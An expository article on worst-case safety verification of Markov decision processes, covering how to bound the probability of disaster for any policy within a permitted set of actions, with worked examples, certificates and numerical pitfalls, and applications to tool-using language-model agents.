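# Worst-case safety of a policy known only to belong to a set of permitted strategies

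## Decision processes, policies and safety thresholds

Worst-case safety analysis deals with automated agents whose exact behaviour nobody can state in advance. An agent's *policy* is the rule it follows to choose its actions. The person responsible for safety does not know the policy but does know a set of policies that contains it, perhaps because other software blocks some of the agent's actions. The worst-case risk is the highest probability of a bad outcome that any policy in the set can produce.

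Software agents built on language models act by issuing tool calls, which are commands to other software, and some of these calls have irreversible effects. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat the language model as an opaque controller that operators replace every few months, so a safety argument about one model does not stay useful for long. They limit the calls the agent may execute, then bound the probability of irreversible harm, such as a deleted database, for every controller that stays within the limits.

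*Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the mathematics to the 1980s, when computer scientists wanted to prove randomised algorithms correct. They found this especially hard for concurrent programs, which run several processes at once in an order that the designer does not control, so a proof has to cover every order. Many papers still call a policy a "scheduler" for this reason.

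### States, actions and policies

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of a finite set of states, an initial state s0, a finite set of actions and a transition function P. The agent has at least one available action in each state. If it takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability P(s, a, s′). The survey *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a grid of six squares. From one square, the robot can head east or southeast. If it heads east, it reaches the square to the east with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4.

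A Markov model assumes that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. This is easy to accept for a robot on a grid but harder to justify for a language-model agent, because the natural state is the whole transcript. Baheri and Wei replace the transcript with a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is inside a protected directory, and calculate how much their bound can rise if the list leaves out relevant information. If the rest of the transcript can shift the next-step probabilities by a total of η, adding up the absolute differences, the bound rises by at most Tη/2 over a task of T steps.

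A policy assigns to every finite history of states and actions a probability distribution over the actions available in the history's last state. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the verification tool Storm, notes that "strategy" and "scheduler" mean the same thing. A *deterministic* policy chooses a single action after each history, while a *randomised* policy can assign probability to several. A *memoryless* policy depends only on the current state, while a *history-dependent* policy can use the whole path. A language model that reads its full transcript and samples its next call is both history-dependent and randomised, which is the most general kind of policy.

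Fixing a policy π removes every choice from the MDP and leaves only chance. The result is the *induced Markov chain*. For a memoryless policy, Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, give its transition probabilities as

P_π(s, s′) = Σ_a π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′),

which is the average of the transition probabilities of the available actions, weighted by how often the policy picks each one. A history-dependent policy may act differently on each visit to the same state. Its chain therefore needs a separate state for every history, and there can be infinitely many of those.

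### Bad states and the threshold

Some states are bad, such as those where the vehicle has crashed or the payment has gone to the wrong account. The probability of a finite path in the induced chain is the product of the transition probabilities along it. The probability of ever reaching a bad state is the sum of these products over all paths that end at their first bad state.

The *safety threshold*, ν, is the highest acceptable probability of reaching a bad state. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, call a policy safe if it reaches a bad state from s0 with probability at most ν. Unless ν = 0, a safe policy in this sense can still reach a bad state on some runs, and in many settings no policy can meet a threshold of 0. In industry, the threshold often comes from a technical standard. Kwiatkowska and colleagues point to safety integrity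 levels, which set acceptable probabilities or rates of failure for safety-critical systems. A typical requirement, from Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, is that brakes fail to deploy with probability at most one in a million.

Many safety rules concern the order of events, so no single state of the original model reveals a breach. One example is "never send a payment before a human has approved it". Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, treat such rules as *regular safety properties*, meaning that every violation shows up after finitely many steps and a finite automaton can recognise the violating sequences of events. The automaton for the payment rule needs three modes, for "no approval yet", "approved" and "violated". Pairing each state of the MDP with each mode gives a larger MDP, the *product*, in which the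 bad states are the pairs whose mode is "violated". The probability of keeping the rule is then one minus the probability of reaching a bad state of the product. The worst case over policies is also the same in both models, since *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) matches the policies of the original model one to one with those of the product. A policy that is memoryless on the product generally needs memory in the original model, because it has to keep track of the automaton's mode.

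### Two small examples

Heck and colleagues use two tiny MDPs in which all of this fits on a page.

In the *two-step example*, the agent passes through two states in a row and acts either carefully or riskily in each. The careful action carries no risk, while the risky action leads to the bad state with probability 0.1 and otherwise moves the agent on. After both decisions, the agent must take a last step, which also leads to the bad state with probability 0.1. The threshold for the probability of reaching the bad state is 0.2. If the agent is careful twice, only the last step is risky, so this probability is 0.1. One risky action, in either state, raises it to 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19. Two risky actions raise it to 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.19 = 0.271, which is over the threshold.

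In the *two-branch example*, the agent has no choice in the starting state and moves left or right with probability 0.5 each. On either side it can take a careful action, which is harmless, or a risky one, which always leads to the bad state. The threshold is 0.5. A policy that takes the risky action on only one side reaches the bad state with probability 0.5, so it meets the threshold exactly. A policy that takes it on both sides always reaches the bad state.

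| First state, or left | Second state, or right | Two-step example (threshold 0.2) | Two-branch example (threshold 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 0.1 | 0 |
| careful | risky | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| risky | careful | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| risky | risky | 0.271 | 1 |

In each example, exactly one of the four deterministic policies is unsafe, and it combines two choices that are acceptable separately. In the two-step example, both risks lie on the same run, so an observer sees the first before the second arises. In the two-branch example, a run visits only one branch. Whether the risky action on the left is acceptable depends on what the policy would have done on the right, which an observer of that run cannot see.

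Randomised policies give the values between those in the table. An agent in the two-step example that tosses a fair coin in each state survives each decision with probability 0.95, so it reaches the bad state with probability 1 − 0.95 · 0.95 · 0.9, or about 0.188. If the agent has memory, it can toss the coin only once and do the opposite in the second state, in which case every run contains exactly one risky action and the probability is 0.19. In the two-branch example, an agent that takes the risk with probability p on the left and q on the right reaches the bad state with probability (p + q)/2, so it is safe exactly when p + q is at most 1.

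### The lowest and highest probability of disaster

For each state s, let V_min(s) and V_max(s) be the infimum and supremum of the probability of reaching a bad state from s, taken over all policies, including randomised and history-dependent ones. In the two-step example, V_min is 0.1 in all three states because the last step is unavoidable, while V_max is 0.271 in the first state, 0.19 in the second and 0.1 in the last. In the two-branch example, V_min is 0 and V_max is 1 at the start and on each side.

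Deterministic memoryless policies are enough to attain the supremum over infinitely many policies. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) cites this as a classical result. Randomising cannot push the probability above V_max, since a random choice between actions gives an average of their probabilities, which never exceeds the largest of them. Memory cannot raise it either, because the future depends only on the present state, so the worst continuation from s is equally available on every visit to s. For tasks of at most T steps, the proof by Baheri and Wei shows that the worst policy is still deterministic, but its choice in a state may depend on how many steps remain.

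So the supremum is a maximum over a finite list. The list can be very long, though, because the number of deterministic memoryless policies can grow exponentially with the number of states, as *Exploiting Adjoints in Property Directed Reachability Analysis* (2023) points out. Verification tools avoid enumerating it by using an equation that links each state to its successors. V_max is 1 in bad states, and everywhere else

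V_max(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · V_max(s′).

V_min satisfies the same equation with a minimum in place of the maximum. Both equations can have several solutions. For example, if the only action in a safe state is "wait", which leaves the agent where it is, the equation reduces to V_max(s) = V_max(s). Any number satisfies this, but the true probability of disaster is 0. The correct solution is the smallest one, the *least fixed point*. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, use this fact to check the results of verification software. Their check takes a number between 0 and 1 for every state, with 1 for the bad states, and applies the right-hand side of the V_max equation once. If no number increases, each is at least V_max for its state. Checking the numbers this way is much simpler than establishing that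 the program that produced them is correct.

Linear programming solves the equation exactly and in polynomial time, but according to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), it often performs worse than other methods once a system has more than a few thousand states. Even the model of a children's board game in Volk and colleagues' tutorial has about 22,500. Most tools therefore use *value iteration*, which starts from 1 in the bad states and 0 elsewhere and applies the equation repeatedly. In the two-step example, the value for the first state rises to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, where it stays.

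The estimates approach V_max from below, so they can understate the risk. A verifier who stopped after two rounds would get 0.19, which is below the threshold of 0.2, and wrongly conclude that every policy is safe. Three rounds are enough for this small example, but a model with cycles may need infinitely many. Until about a decade ago, value iteration in popular model checkers produced only these lower bounds and had no sound rule for when to stop. Newer variants have accuracy guarantees.

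### Which policies have to be safe?

If the policy is known, the verifier only has to check whether that policy is safe. The calculation uses a single Markov chain and involves no maximum or minimum. In the two-step example, the policy that takes one risk passes at 0.19.

Before building an agent, a designer wants to know whether a safe policy exists, which is true exactly when V_min(s0) ≤ ν. In the two-step example, no policy meets a threshold of 0.05, because the last step alone contributes 0.1 whatever the agent does. Finding a safe policy is the *synthesis* problem, which Junges and colleagues study for a robot that must cross a room while a janitor moves unpredictably.

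When the policy is unknown, every policy the agent might be following has to be safe. If nothing is known about the agent, this means V_max(s0) ≤ ν. Kwiatkowska and colleagues define verification the same way in their 2021 survey, so an MDP satisfies a probability bound only if the bound holds under all strategies. In the two-step example, V_max(s0) is 0.271, so the example fails at its threshold of 0.2 but would pass at 0.3 without any knowledge of the agent.

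Partial knowledge of the agent's policy can lower the worst-case probability of disaster. Suppose the operator of the two-step system disables the risky action in the second state. Dräger and colleagues call such a rule, which leaves the agent a set of allowed actions in each state, a *multi-strategy*. The worst remaining policy takes the risk in the first state and is careful in the second, so the highest probability of disaster falls from 0.271 to 0.19 and the system passes. Such knowledge matters even more in the two-branch example, where V_min(s0) is 0, V_max(s0) is 1, and randomised policies produce every value in between, so we cannot tell from the MDP alone how dangerous the agent is.

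## Permitted sets of policies and their worst-case violation probability

A verifier's knowledge of an unknown agent usually comes from a restriction on the agent's actions, such as the operator disabling the risky action in the second state of the two-step example. The *permitted set* contains every policy that respects the restriction. When the restriction applies to each state separately, finding the worst case over this set takes no more work than computing V_max for a completely unknown agent.

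### Multi-strategies and compliant policies

A *deterministic multi-strategy* θ assigns to each state s a nonempty set θ(s) of allowed actions, since the agent must always act. A policy *complies* with θ if, in every state s, it gives positive probability only to actions in θ(s). Even a strict multi-strategy can leave many compliant policies. If θ allows two actions in each of 20 states and one action everywhere else, about a million deterministic memoryless policies comply, as do infinitely many that randomise or use memory.

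Randomness can also enter the rule itself in two ways. In one, used by Junges and colleagues, each state has a set of permitted probability distributions over actions, and a policy complies if the distribution it uses in each state belongs to that state's set. For example, a rule could let a robot either toss a fair coin between east and south or always go south, and forbid every other mixture. A deterministic multi-strategy is the special case in which every permitted distribution puts all its probability on one action. Read literally, this special case forbids a policy from tossing a coin between two allowed actions, while the definition above permits it. The worst case is the same either way, because tossing the coin only averages the risks of the two actions.

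Dräger and colleagues instead use a probability distribution over sets of actions. Each time the agent has to choose, a random draw selects one of the sets, and the agent may take any action in it. In their example, the draw for a robot at its starting location yields the set {east, south} half the time. It yields only south 30% of the time and only east the remaining 20%. When it gets both actions, it goes south with some probability x of its own choosing. Overall, it goes south with probability 0.3 + 0.5x, which can be anything from 0.3 to 0.8. A policy that goes each way half the time complies, with x = 0.4. A policy that goes east with probability 0.8 does not, because the robot can go east with probability at most 0.7. In general, a compliant policy has the form

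π(a | s) = Σ_B θ(s, B) · d(a | s, B),

where the sum runs over the sets B that contain a, θ(s, B) is the probability of drawing B in state s, and d(· | s, B) is the agent's own distribution over the actions in B.

Any rule of this kind can also be described as a set of distributions. In the robot example, this is the set of all distributions that give south a probability between 0.3 and 0.8. With a distribution over sets, the software that enforces the rule draws a set and the agent complies by choosing any action from it, whereas a set of distributions requires the agent to randomise correctly by itself. An observer cannot tell from a single action whether the agent did so.

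### The worst case over compliant policies

Let V_θ(s) be the supremum, over all policies that comply with θ, of the probability of reaching a bad state from state s. Its value at the initial state, V_θ(s0), is the *worst-case violation probability* of the permitted set. Dräger and colleagues call a multi-strategy *sound* for a requirement if every compliant policy meets the requirement. For a safety threshold ν, this means V_θ(s0) ≤ ν. Junges and colleagues use the word "safe" for the same property.

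The definition needs a supremum because some permitted sets have no worst policy. Suppose a rule for the two-branch example requires the agent to take the risky action with probability strictly below 0.5 on each side. Every compliant policy then reaches the bad state with probability below 0.5, but some come arbitrarily close to 0.5. The supremum is therefore 0.5, so the rule is sound at the example's threshold of 0.5 but not at any lower threshold.

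This definition does not depend on how likely the agent is to follow a particular policy. One dangerous policy among a million compliant ones makes a multi-strategy unsound, even if no plausible agent would behave that way. However, the guarantee also needs no assumptions about how the agent was built, and it still holds if an operator swaps in a different agent that obeys the same multi-strategy.

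The permitted set of a multi-strategy is *statewise*, meaning that the actions it allows in one state do not depend on what the policy does in other states. A rule such as "take the risky action on at most one of the two sides" instead gives a *linked* set, for which the method below can overstate the worst-case violation probability.

### Deleting the forbidden actions

To compute the worst-case violation probability of a deterministic multi-strategy θ, one first removes from each state the actions that θ forbids there, leaving the transition probabilities of the remaining actions unchanged. One then computes the maximal probability of reaching a bad state in the resulting *restricted MDP*.

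This works because the policies of the restricted MDP are exactly the policies of the original MDP that comply with θ. Each of them induces the same Markov chain in both models, so it has the same probability of disaster in both. The supremum over compliant policies is therefore the ordinary V_max of the restricted MDP. The equation from the previous section carries over with a smaller choice of actions: V_θ is 1 in bad states, and everywhere else

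V_θ(s) = max_{a ∈ θ(s)} Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · V_θ(s′).

In the two-step example, we can solve this equation by *backward induction*, starting from the last state. We consider two multi-strategies, one that forbids the risky action in the second state and one that forbids it in the first.

| State | Risk forbidden in the second state | Risk forbidden in the first state |
|---|---|---|
| last | 0.1 | 0.1 |
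| second | 0.1 | max(0.1, 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1) = 0.19 |
| first | max(0.1, 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1) = 0.19 | 0.19 |

Both rules are sound at the threshold of 0.2, with the same worst-case violation probability of 0.19. They differ in the risk that remains once the agent has reached the second state, which is 0.1 under one rule and up to 0.19 under the other. Allowing every action that at least one of the two rules allows would restore the full MDP, whose worst-case violation probability is 0.271.

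Randomised rules need a small change. If θ gives a state a finite set of distributions, Junges and colleagues create one new action for each distribution, with transition probabilities equal to the corresponding average over the original actions. They then solve the resulting MDP as usual. If θ is a distribution over sets of actions, the worst agent takes the most dangerous action in whichever set it gets, so the equation becomes

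V_θ(s) = Σ_B θ(s, B) · max_{a ∈ B} Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · V_θ(s′).

Suppose a fresh coin toss decides whether the risky action is available in each of the first two states of the two-step example. The worst-case violation probability from the second state is 0.5 · 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.19 = 0.145. In the first state, the careful action gives 0.145 and the risky action gives 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.145 = 0.2305, so the worst-case probability from there is their average, about 0.188. This rule is therefore sound at 0.2, even though it never permanently rules out either risky action.

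### Why the smallest solution is the right one

Backward induction works in the two-step example because no run returns to an earlier state. When a model has loops, the value of a state can depend on itself, which is how the false solutions mentioned in the previous section arise.

For example, suppose an idle state has two allowed actions. "Wait" leaves the agent where it is. "Try" leads to the bad state with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a safe state where the run ends. The equation for the idle state is V = max(V, 0.1), and every number from 0.1 to 1 satisfies it. The correct value is 0.1, since the agent can try only once. A value of 0.8 satisfies the equation only because waiting leads back to the same state, whose value is assumed to be 0.8, and no permitted policy reaches the bad state with that probability.

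The smallest solution is always the correct one. To prove this, let V_n(s) be the highest probability of reaching a bad state from s within n steps. V_0 is 1 in bad states and 0 elsewhere, and applying the right-hand side of the equation to V_n gives V_{n+1}. Any run that reaches a bad state does so after finitely many steps, so V_n rises towards V_θ as n grows. Now let u be any solution with values between 0 and 1. Then V_0 ≤ u in every state. The right-hand side is *monotone*, meaning that larger inputs never give smaller outputs, so applying it to both V_0 and u shows that V_1 ≤ u. Repeating this step shows that V_n ≤ u for every n, so V_θ ≤ u. Since V_θ is itself a solution, it is the smallest.

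A common correction sets the value to 0 in every state from which no bad state is reachable. This removes some false solutions, but not those at the idle state, because a bad state is reachable from it. The lecture slides *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (Katoen, 2018) describe the corrected equation as having a unique solution, but the idle state is a counterexample. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2011) correctly states that the equation for the minimum has a unique solution once the states with minimum probability 0 have the value 0, but that for the maximum one still has to take the least solution.

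### Proving an upper bound without solving the equation

The argument above never uses the fact that u solves the equation exactly. It only needs the right-hand side not to exceed u. So let u be any function that is at least 0 everywhere and at least 1 in bad states, and suppose that

Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · u(s′) ≤ u(s)

for every other state s and every allowed action a ∈ θ(s). Then V_θ(s) ≤ u(s) for every state s. In words, if no allowed action can raise the average value of u, then u is an upper bound on the risk. This is the check that Chatterjee and colleagues use on the output of verification software, here with the forbidden actions left out. If u(s0) is also at most ν, the multi-strategy is sound.

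Suppose the rule forbids the risky action in the second state of the two-step example, and let u be 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 in the three states in order. The largest average the agent can reach from the first state is 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19, which is below 0.2, and the other two states give exactly 0.1. So 0.2 is a valid bound, although the true worst case is 0.19. However, a set of true upper bounds can fail the check. If we raise the second number to 0.15, it is still a correct bound for the second state, but the average from the first state becomes 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.15 = 0.235, which exceeds 0.2.

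A certificate for one multi-strategy also works for any stricter one, since forbidding more actions only removes inequalities. So an operator who disables another tool after deployment does not have to redo the proof. Allowing a new action adds one inequality in each state where the agent may use it.

Proving that a multi-strategy is unsound requires evidence that some compliant policy has a risk above ν. Reversing the inequality is not enough, because in the idle state the value 1 satisfies u ≤ max(u, 0.1) even though the real risk is only 0.1. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a second number to each state, which bounds the distance to a bad state along actions that support the claimed risk. A state can then be assigned positive risk only if those actions can reach a bad state in finitely many steps.

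Ordinary computer arithmetic can invalidate these certificates, because a rounding error in the last decimal place may violate an inequality that holds exactly. Chatterjee and colleagues found that rounding up when computing upper bounds, and down when computing lower bounds, significantly increased the number of valid certificates. Their checker, which uses exact fractions, helped them find bugs in their own implementation.

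### Linear programming and value iteration

The same inequalities turn the search for V_θ into a *linear program*, the problem of minimising a linear function subject to linear constraints. The program has one variable x_s for each state and minimises their sum, subject to

- x_s = 1 for bad states and x_s ≥ 0 for all others
- x_s ≥ Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · x_s′ for every other state s and every a ∈ θ(s).

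Every assignment that meets these constraints is an upper bound, and minimising the sum gives the smallest. For the full two-step example, the constraints are x₃ ≥ 0.1 for the last state, x₂ ≥ x₃ and x₂ ≥ 0.1 + 0.9x₃ for the second, and x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ ≥ 0.1 + 0.9x₂ for the first. The solution is x₃ = 0.1, x₂ = 0.19 and x₁ = 0.271. Disabling the risky action in the second state removes the constraint x₂ ≥ 0.1 + 0.9x₃, so x₂ drops to 0.1 and x₁ to 0.19.

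Value iteration, the usual method for large models, computes V_0, V_1, V_2 and so on. Many tools stop once a round changes no value by more than some small ε, such as 10⁻⁶, but small changes can continue for many rounds and add up. For example, an agent's only allowed action might cause a disaster with probability 10⁻⁷, end the run safely with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise leave everything as it was. Disaster and a safe ending are equally likely, so the risk is 0.5. The first round raises the estimate from 0 to 10⁻⁷, which is a smaller change than ε, so the program stops and reports a risk of 10⁻⁷.

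For very small probabilities, Forejt and colleagues suggest comparing the change with the current estimate, but they warn that neither test guarantees an accurate result. In this example, the relative test with the same ε would stop at about 0.083, a sixth of the true risk.

The problem also affects real tools. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) reports results from Storm and PRISM, another widely used model checker, on a small MDP in which the maximal probability is 0.75. With ε set to 10⁻⁶, both returned 0.7248. If the target had been a bad state and the threshold 0.73, both would have reported an unsafe system as safe. Reducing ε to 10⁻⁸ gave 0.7497, but the output would not have shown the user how large the remaining error was.

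*Interval iteration* solves this by running a second sequence that starts from 1 and moves down. The true value lies between the two sequences, so the program can stop when they are close enough. In a loop such as the one in the idle state, however, the upper sequence would stay at 1, because max(1, 0.1) = 1. The algorithm therefore first finds each group of states in which some policy could circulate forever, merges the group into one state, and keeps only the actions that lead out of it. In the idle state, this deletes "wait" and leaves "try", with a value of 0.1. On Quatmann and Katoen's small MDP, interval iteration gave the right answer but needed about 300,000 rounds.

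Their own method splits the risk into two parts: the probability of disaster within k steps, and the probability of disaster later. To bound the second part, it uses the probability that a run is still undecided after k steps. For a Markov chain, it computes for each undecided state the ratio

(probability of disaster within k steps) / (probability that the run is decided within k steps).

The smallest of these ratios is a lower bound on the risk from any undecided state, and the largest is an upper bound. The slow example has only one such state, and after a single step its ratio is 10⁻⁷ / (2 · 10⁻⁷) = 0.5, the exact answer. The gain is smaller on ordinary benchmarks, where the average speed-up is about 20%.

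*Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) starts from the naive result instead. The algorithm guesses a slightly higher value for each state and uses the inequality from the previous subsection to test whether the guess is a valid upper bound. If the guess fails, the algorithm refines the lower bound and tries again. Difficult models may need many attempts, in which case the other methods can be faster.

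### Memory and randomness do not raise the maximum

The restricted MDP is an ordinary MDP, so the argument from the previous section applies unchanged, and some deterministic memoryless policy that complies with θ attains V_θ.

In every state with a positive risk, this policy has to choose an allowed action that attains the maximum in the equation and can bring the agent closer to a bad state. Such an action always exists, and a policy built from these actions achieves exactly V_θ. Attaining the maximum is not enough by itself. In the idle state, both "wait" and "try" attain it, because each gives 0.1, but an agent that always waits never reaches the bad state, so its risk is 0.

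*Policy iteration* finds a worst policy by starting with any deterministic memoryless policy and repeatedly making it more dangerous. Each round computes the policy's risk from every state and switches to a more dangerous action wherever there is one. Forejt and colleagues stress that it should switch only when the new action is strictly more dangerous. Otherwise it could replace "try" with "wait", which looks equally risky in the equation, and end up with a harmless policy. The procedure must end because each change makes the policy strictly less safe and there are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies.

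For a verifier, this means that a language-model agent that reads its entire transcript and samples its actions has the same worst case as a lookup table with one action per state. Learning that an agent has no memory or never randomises therefore does not lower the bound, though learning that it never takes a certain action might.

With randomised multi-strategies, the permitted set may contain no deterministic policy, so the worst policy may have to randomise. For example, the robot that must go south with probability between 0.3 and 0.8 cannot follow a deterministic policy. Its worst policy is still memoryless and goes south with probability 0.3 or 0.8, depending on which direction is more dangerous.

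The result applies only to finding the highest or lowest probability of reaching a set of states. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (2026) gives examples in which achieving a particular probability requires memory or randomness. In the two-branch example, a risk of exactly 0.25 requires randomising, since the deterministic policies give only 0, 0.5 and 1. According to *noDice* (2026), maximising a conditional probability, that of reaching a state given that some other event occurs, can also require finite memory. Calculating how likely a leak is, given that the run passed its audit, therefore needs different methods.

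### An adversarial environment

So far, everything outside the agent has behaved according to fixed probabilities. But some environments contain other decision-makers, such as a user who tries to trick the agent or a second robot that gets in the way. Dräger and colleagues model this with a *turn-based stochastic game*. Each state belongs either to the agent (the controller) or to the environment. The owner of the current state picks an action, and that state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. An MDP is a game in which one player owns no states.

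In a game, a multi-strategy restricts only the controller. The multi-strategy is sound if the requirement holds for every compliant controller policy and every environment strategy. The worst-case violation probability is therefore a supremum over compliant policies and environment strategies.

A verifier who knows nothing about the agent beyond its multi-strategy assumes the worst about both the agent and the environment. Both sets of choices maximise the risk, so a single imaginary player can make all of them. In their proofs, Dräger and colleagues delete the controller's forbidden actions, keep all of the environment's actions, and treat the result as one MDP. Giving one player control over both sides does not overstate the risk through extra coordination, because that player's worst policy is deterministic and memoryless and therefore splits into a separate strategy for each side.

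Suppose an adversary can choose between risks of 0.1 and 0.15 in the last step of the two-step example. With the risky action forbidden in the second state, the values from last to first are now 0.15, 0.15 and 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.15 = 0.235. The multi-strategy was sound when the last risk was fixed at 0.1, but it no longer meets the threshold of 0.2. Forbidding the risky action in both states lowers the worst case to 0.15.

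When a designer is looking for a safe policy, the controller minimises the risk while the environment maximises it, so the equation has a minimum in the controller's states and a maximum in the environment's. Dräger and colleagues note that deciding whether such a policy exists is in the complexity class NP ∩ co-NP, and that value iteration and policy iteration solve the problem efficiently in practice. Checking whether a given multi-strategy is sound needs only the linear program for an MDP.

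The same approach works for expected costs. In one of Dräger and colleagues' examples, a robot moves between four locations, and a second robot may block it when it heads east. The first robot must arrive in at most five moves on average. Going south first and then east takes an average of 3.5 moves when the second robot is least helpful. A multi-strategy that allows both south and east at the start, and a single action at each of the two locations that follow, averages exactly five moves in the worst case, so it is sound.

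The modeller decides whether to treat part of the environment as random or adversarial. Junges and colleagues use a Markov chain to model a janitor who wanders through the room at random, and combine it with the robot's MDP. Treating the janitor as an adversary who can make any of the same moves would give a conservative bound on the violation probability, because random wandering is one of the adversary's options. The random model gives a lower probability, but it would understate the risk from a janitor who tends to walk towards the robot.

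### A limited number of steps

Many tasks limit the agent to at most T steps, and the verifier then needs only the probability of disaster within those steps. This is V_T from the argument about least solutions, and value iteration computes it exactly in T rounds, apart from rounding errors. A value that is too low for an endless run can therefore be correct for a short one. In the slow example, the eventual risk is 0.5, but the risk within 1,000 steps is about one in ten thousand.

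A deadline can make the worst policy depend on the time left. For example, a state might have a quick action that causes a disaster immediately with probability 0.1, and a slow action that causes one with probability 0.5 but takes two steps. If one step remains, the quick action is worse because the slow one can't cause harm in time. If two steps remain, the slow action is worse. An agent that may arrive in this state early or late does the most damage by choosing according to the time left, but a memoryless policy must use the same action in both cases. Adding the number of remaining steps to the state lets a memoryless policy choose by time. It also lets the multi-strategy depend on the time, for instance by forbidding slow actions early in a task.

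Time-limited requirements can call for memory for reasons other than keeping track of time. *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) describes a requirement that the system leave its starting state, return at once, and then stay there for a given number of steps. One action is best for leaving and another for staying, but the agent takes both in the same state, so a policy without memory cannot distinguish the two situations.

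Backward recursion also extends to systems with continuous states, such as the position and speed of a vehicle. In *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) prove that, under mild continuity conditions, a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and the time attains the highest possible probability of staying safe. Their recursion minimises the risk because they assume that a designer chooses the controls. Replacing the minimum with a maximum over the permitted controls gives the worst case. Neither version can be computed exactly, because that would require solving a separate optimisation problem for each of uncountably many states.

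One way to avoid this problem is to use a *stochastic barrier function*, a function B that is at least 0 everywhere and at least 1 in unsafe states. If the expected value of B rises by at most β in one step from any safe state, then the probability of reaching an unsafe state within H steps of starting at x₀ is at most B(x₀) + βH. To cover a whole permitted set, β has to be large enough for every permitted control. If β is 0, the bound does not grow with H, and B works just like the certificate u.

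The quality of the bound depends heavily on the choice of the barrier B. Laurenti and Lahijanian consider a point on a line that starts within 0.25 of zero, moves by a random amount with standard deviation 0.1 at each step, and must stay within 1 of zero for ten steps. With a well-chosen polynomial barrier of degree four, the bound on the risk is 0.1725. The simplest barrier, which is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, gives a useless bound of 1. The true risk is below 0.02, so even the polynomial barrier overstates it by a factor of more than eight. Dividing the continuous space into finitely many regions can give much tighter bounds but requires more computation.

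## Conservative, exact and optimistic computations

For a statewise set, deleting the forbidden actions and solving the restricted MDP gives the exact worst-case violation probability. Other permitted sets are harder to handle, and verifiers often compute an upper or lower bound instead. An upper bound can prove that every permitted policy stays within a safety limit, but a lower bound can only prove that some permitted policy exceeds it.

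### What a computed value can prove

A *conservative bound* is never below the worst-case violation probability, so if the bound is at most the threshold ν, every permitted policy is safe. A bound above ν is inconclusive, because the true worst case may still be at most ν. An *exact* computation returns the worst-case probability itself, which determines whether every permitted policy is safe.

An *optimistic estimate* assumes that unknown behaviour is favourable, so it may be too low. Suppose a tester who knows nothing about the agent in the two-step example tries only policies that take a single risk. The highest risk the tester finds is 0.19, which is below the threshold of 0.2, although the true worst case is 0.271. An estimate below ν therefore cannot certify safety. If the estimate is above ν, however, at least one permitted policy has a risk above ν, so the set is unsafe.

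"Non-conservative" can describe either an exact value or an optimistic estimate. In robust optimisation, conservatism is a defect. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012), for example, aims to avoid planning for a combination of misfortunes that rarely happens, so a less conservative value there is a tighter one. Engineers, however, also call an estimate non-conservative when it understates a danger. Anyone reading that a risk figure is non-conservative has to find out which meaning applies, because, of the two, only an exact value can certify safety.

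The same number can be conservative for one permitted set and exact for another. In the two-step example, 0.271 is exact if nothing is known about the agent, but conservative if the agent is known to take at most one risky action. In that case the exact value is 0.19, which would be optimistic if nothing were known about the agent.

Conservatism has several causes, including loose barrier functions, interval models of the environment and coarse approximations of neural networks. The cause examined here is the use of a method designed for statewise sets on a linked set.

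### Linked sets and the statewise closure

Suppose a verifier knows that the agent in the two-step example takes at most one risky action. Three deterministic policies satisfy this: careful twice, careful then risky, and risky then careful. The worst of them has a risk of 0.19, so the set passes at a threshold of 0.2. The set is linked, because the agent may take the second risk only if it declined the first.

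Deleting forbidden actions does not help here, since each action in each state belongs to at least one permitted policy. The method can only handle the *statewise closure*, the smallest statewise set that contains all the permitted policies, which allows in each state any action that at least one of them takes there. The closure in this example is the whole MDP, whose worst case is 0.271, so the set now fails. The closure's worst case is always a conservative bound, because the closure contains every permitted policy. In this example, the entire gap between the bound and the true worst case comes from one policy that the closure adds, the one that takes both risks.

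Junges and colleagues give a similar example. Their agent chooses between a and b in one state and between c and d in another, and a policy is safe if it reaches the bad state with probability at most 0.3. Three of the four deterministic policies are safe. The fourth, which combines a with c, reaches the bad state with probability 0.36. A permissive scheduler built from the three safe policies has to allow both actions in both states, so it also allows the fourth. Junges and colleagues conclude that collecting safe policies is not enough, because the agent must also follow the same safe policy in every state.

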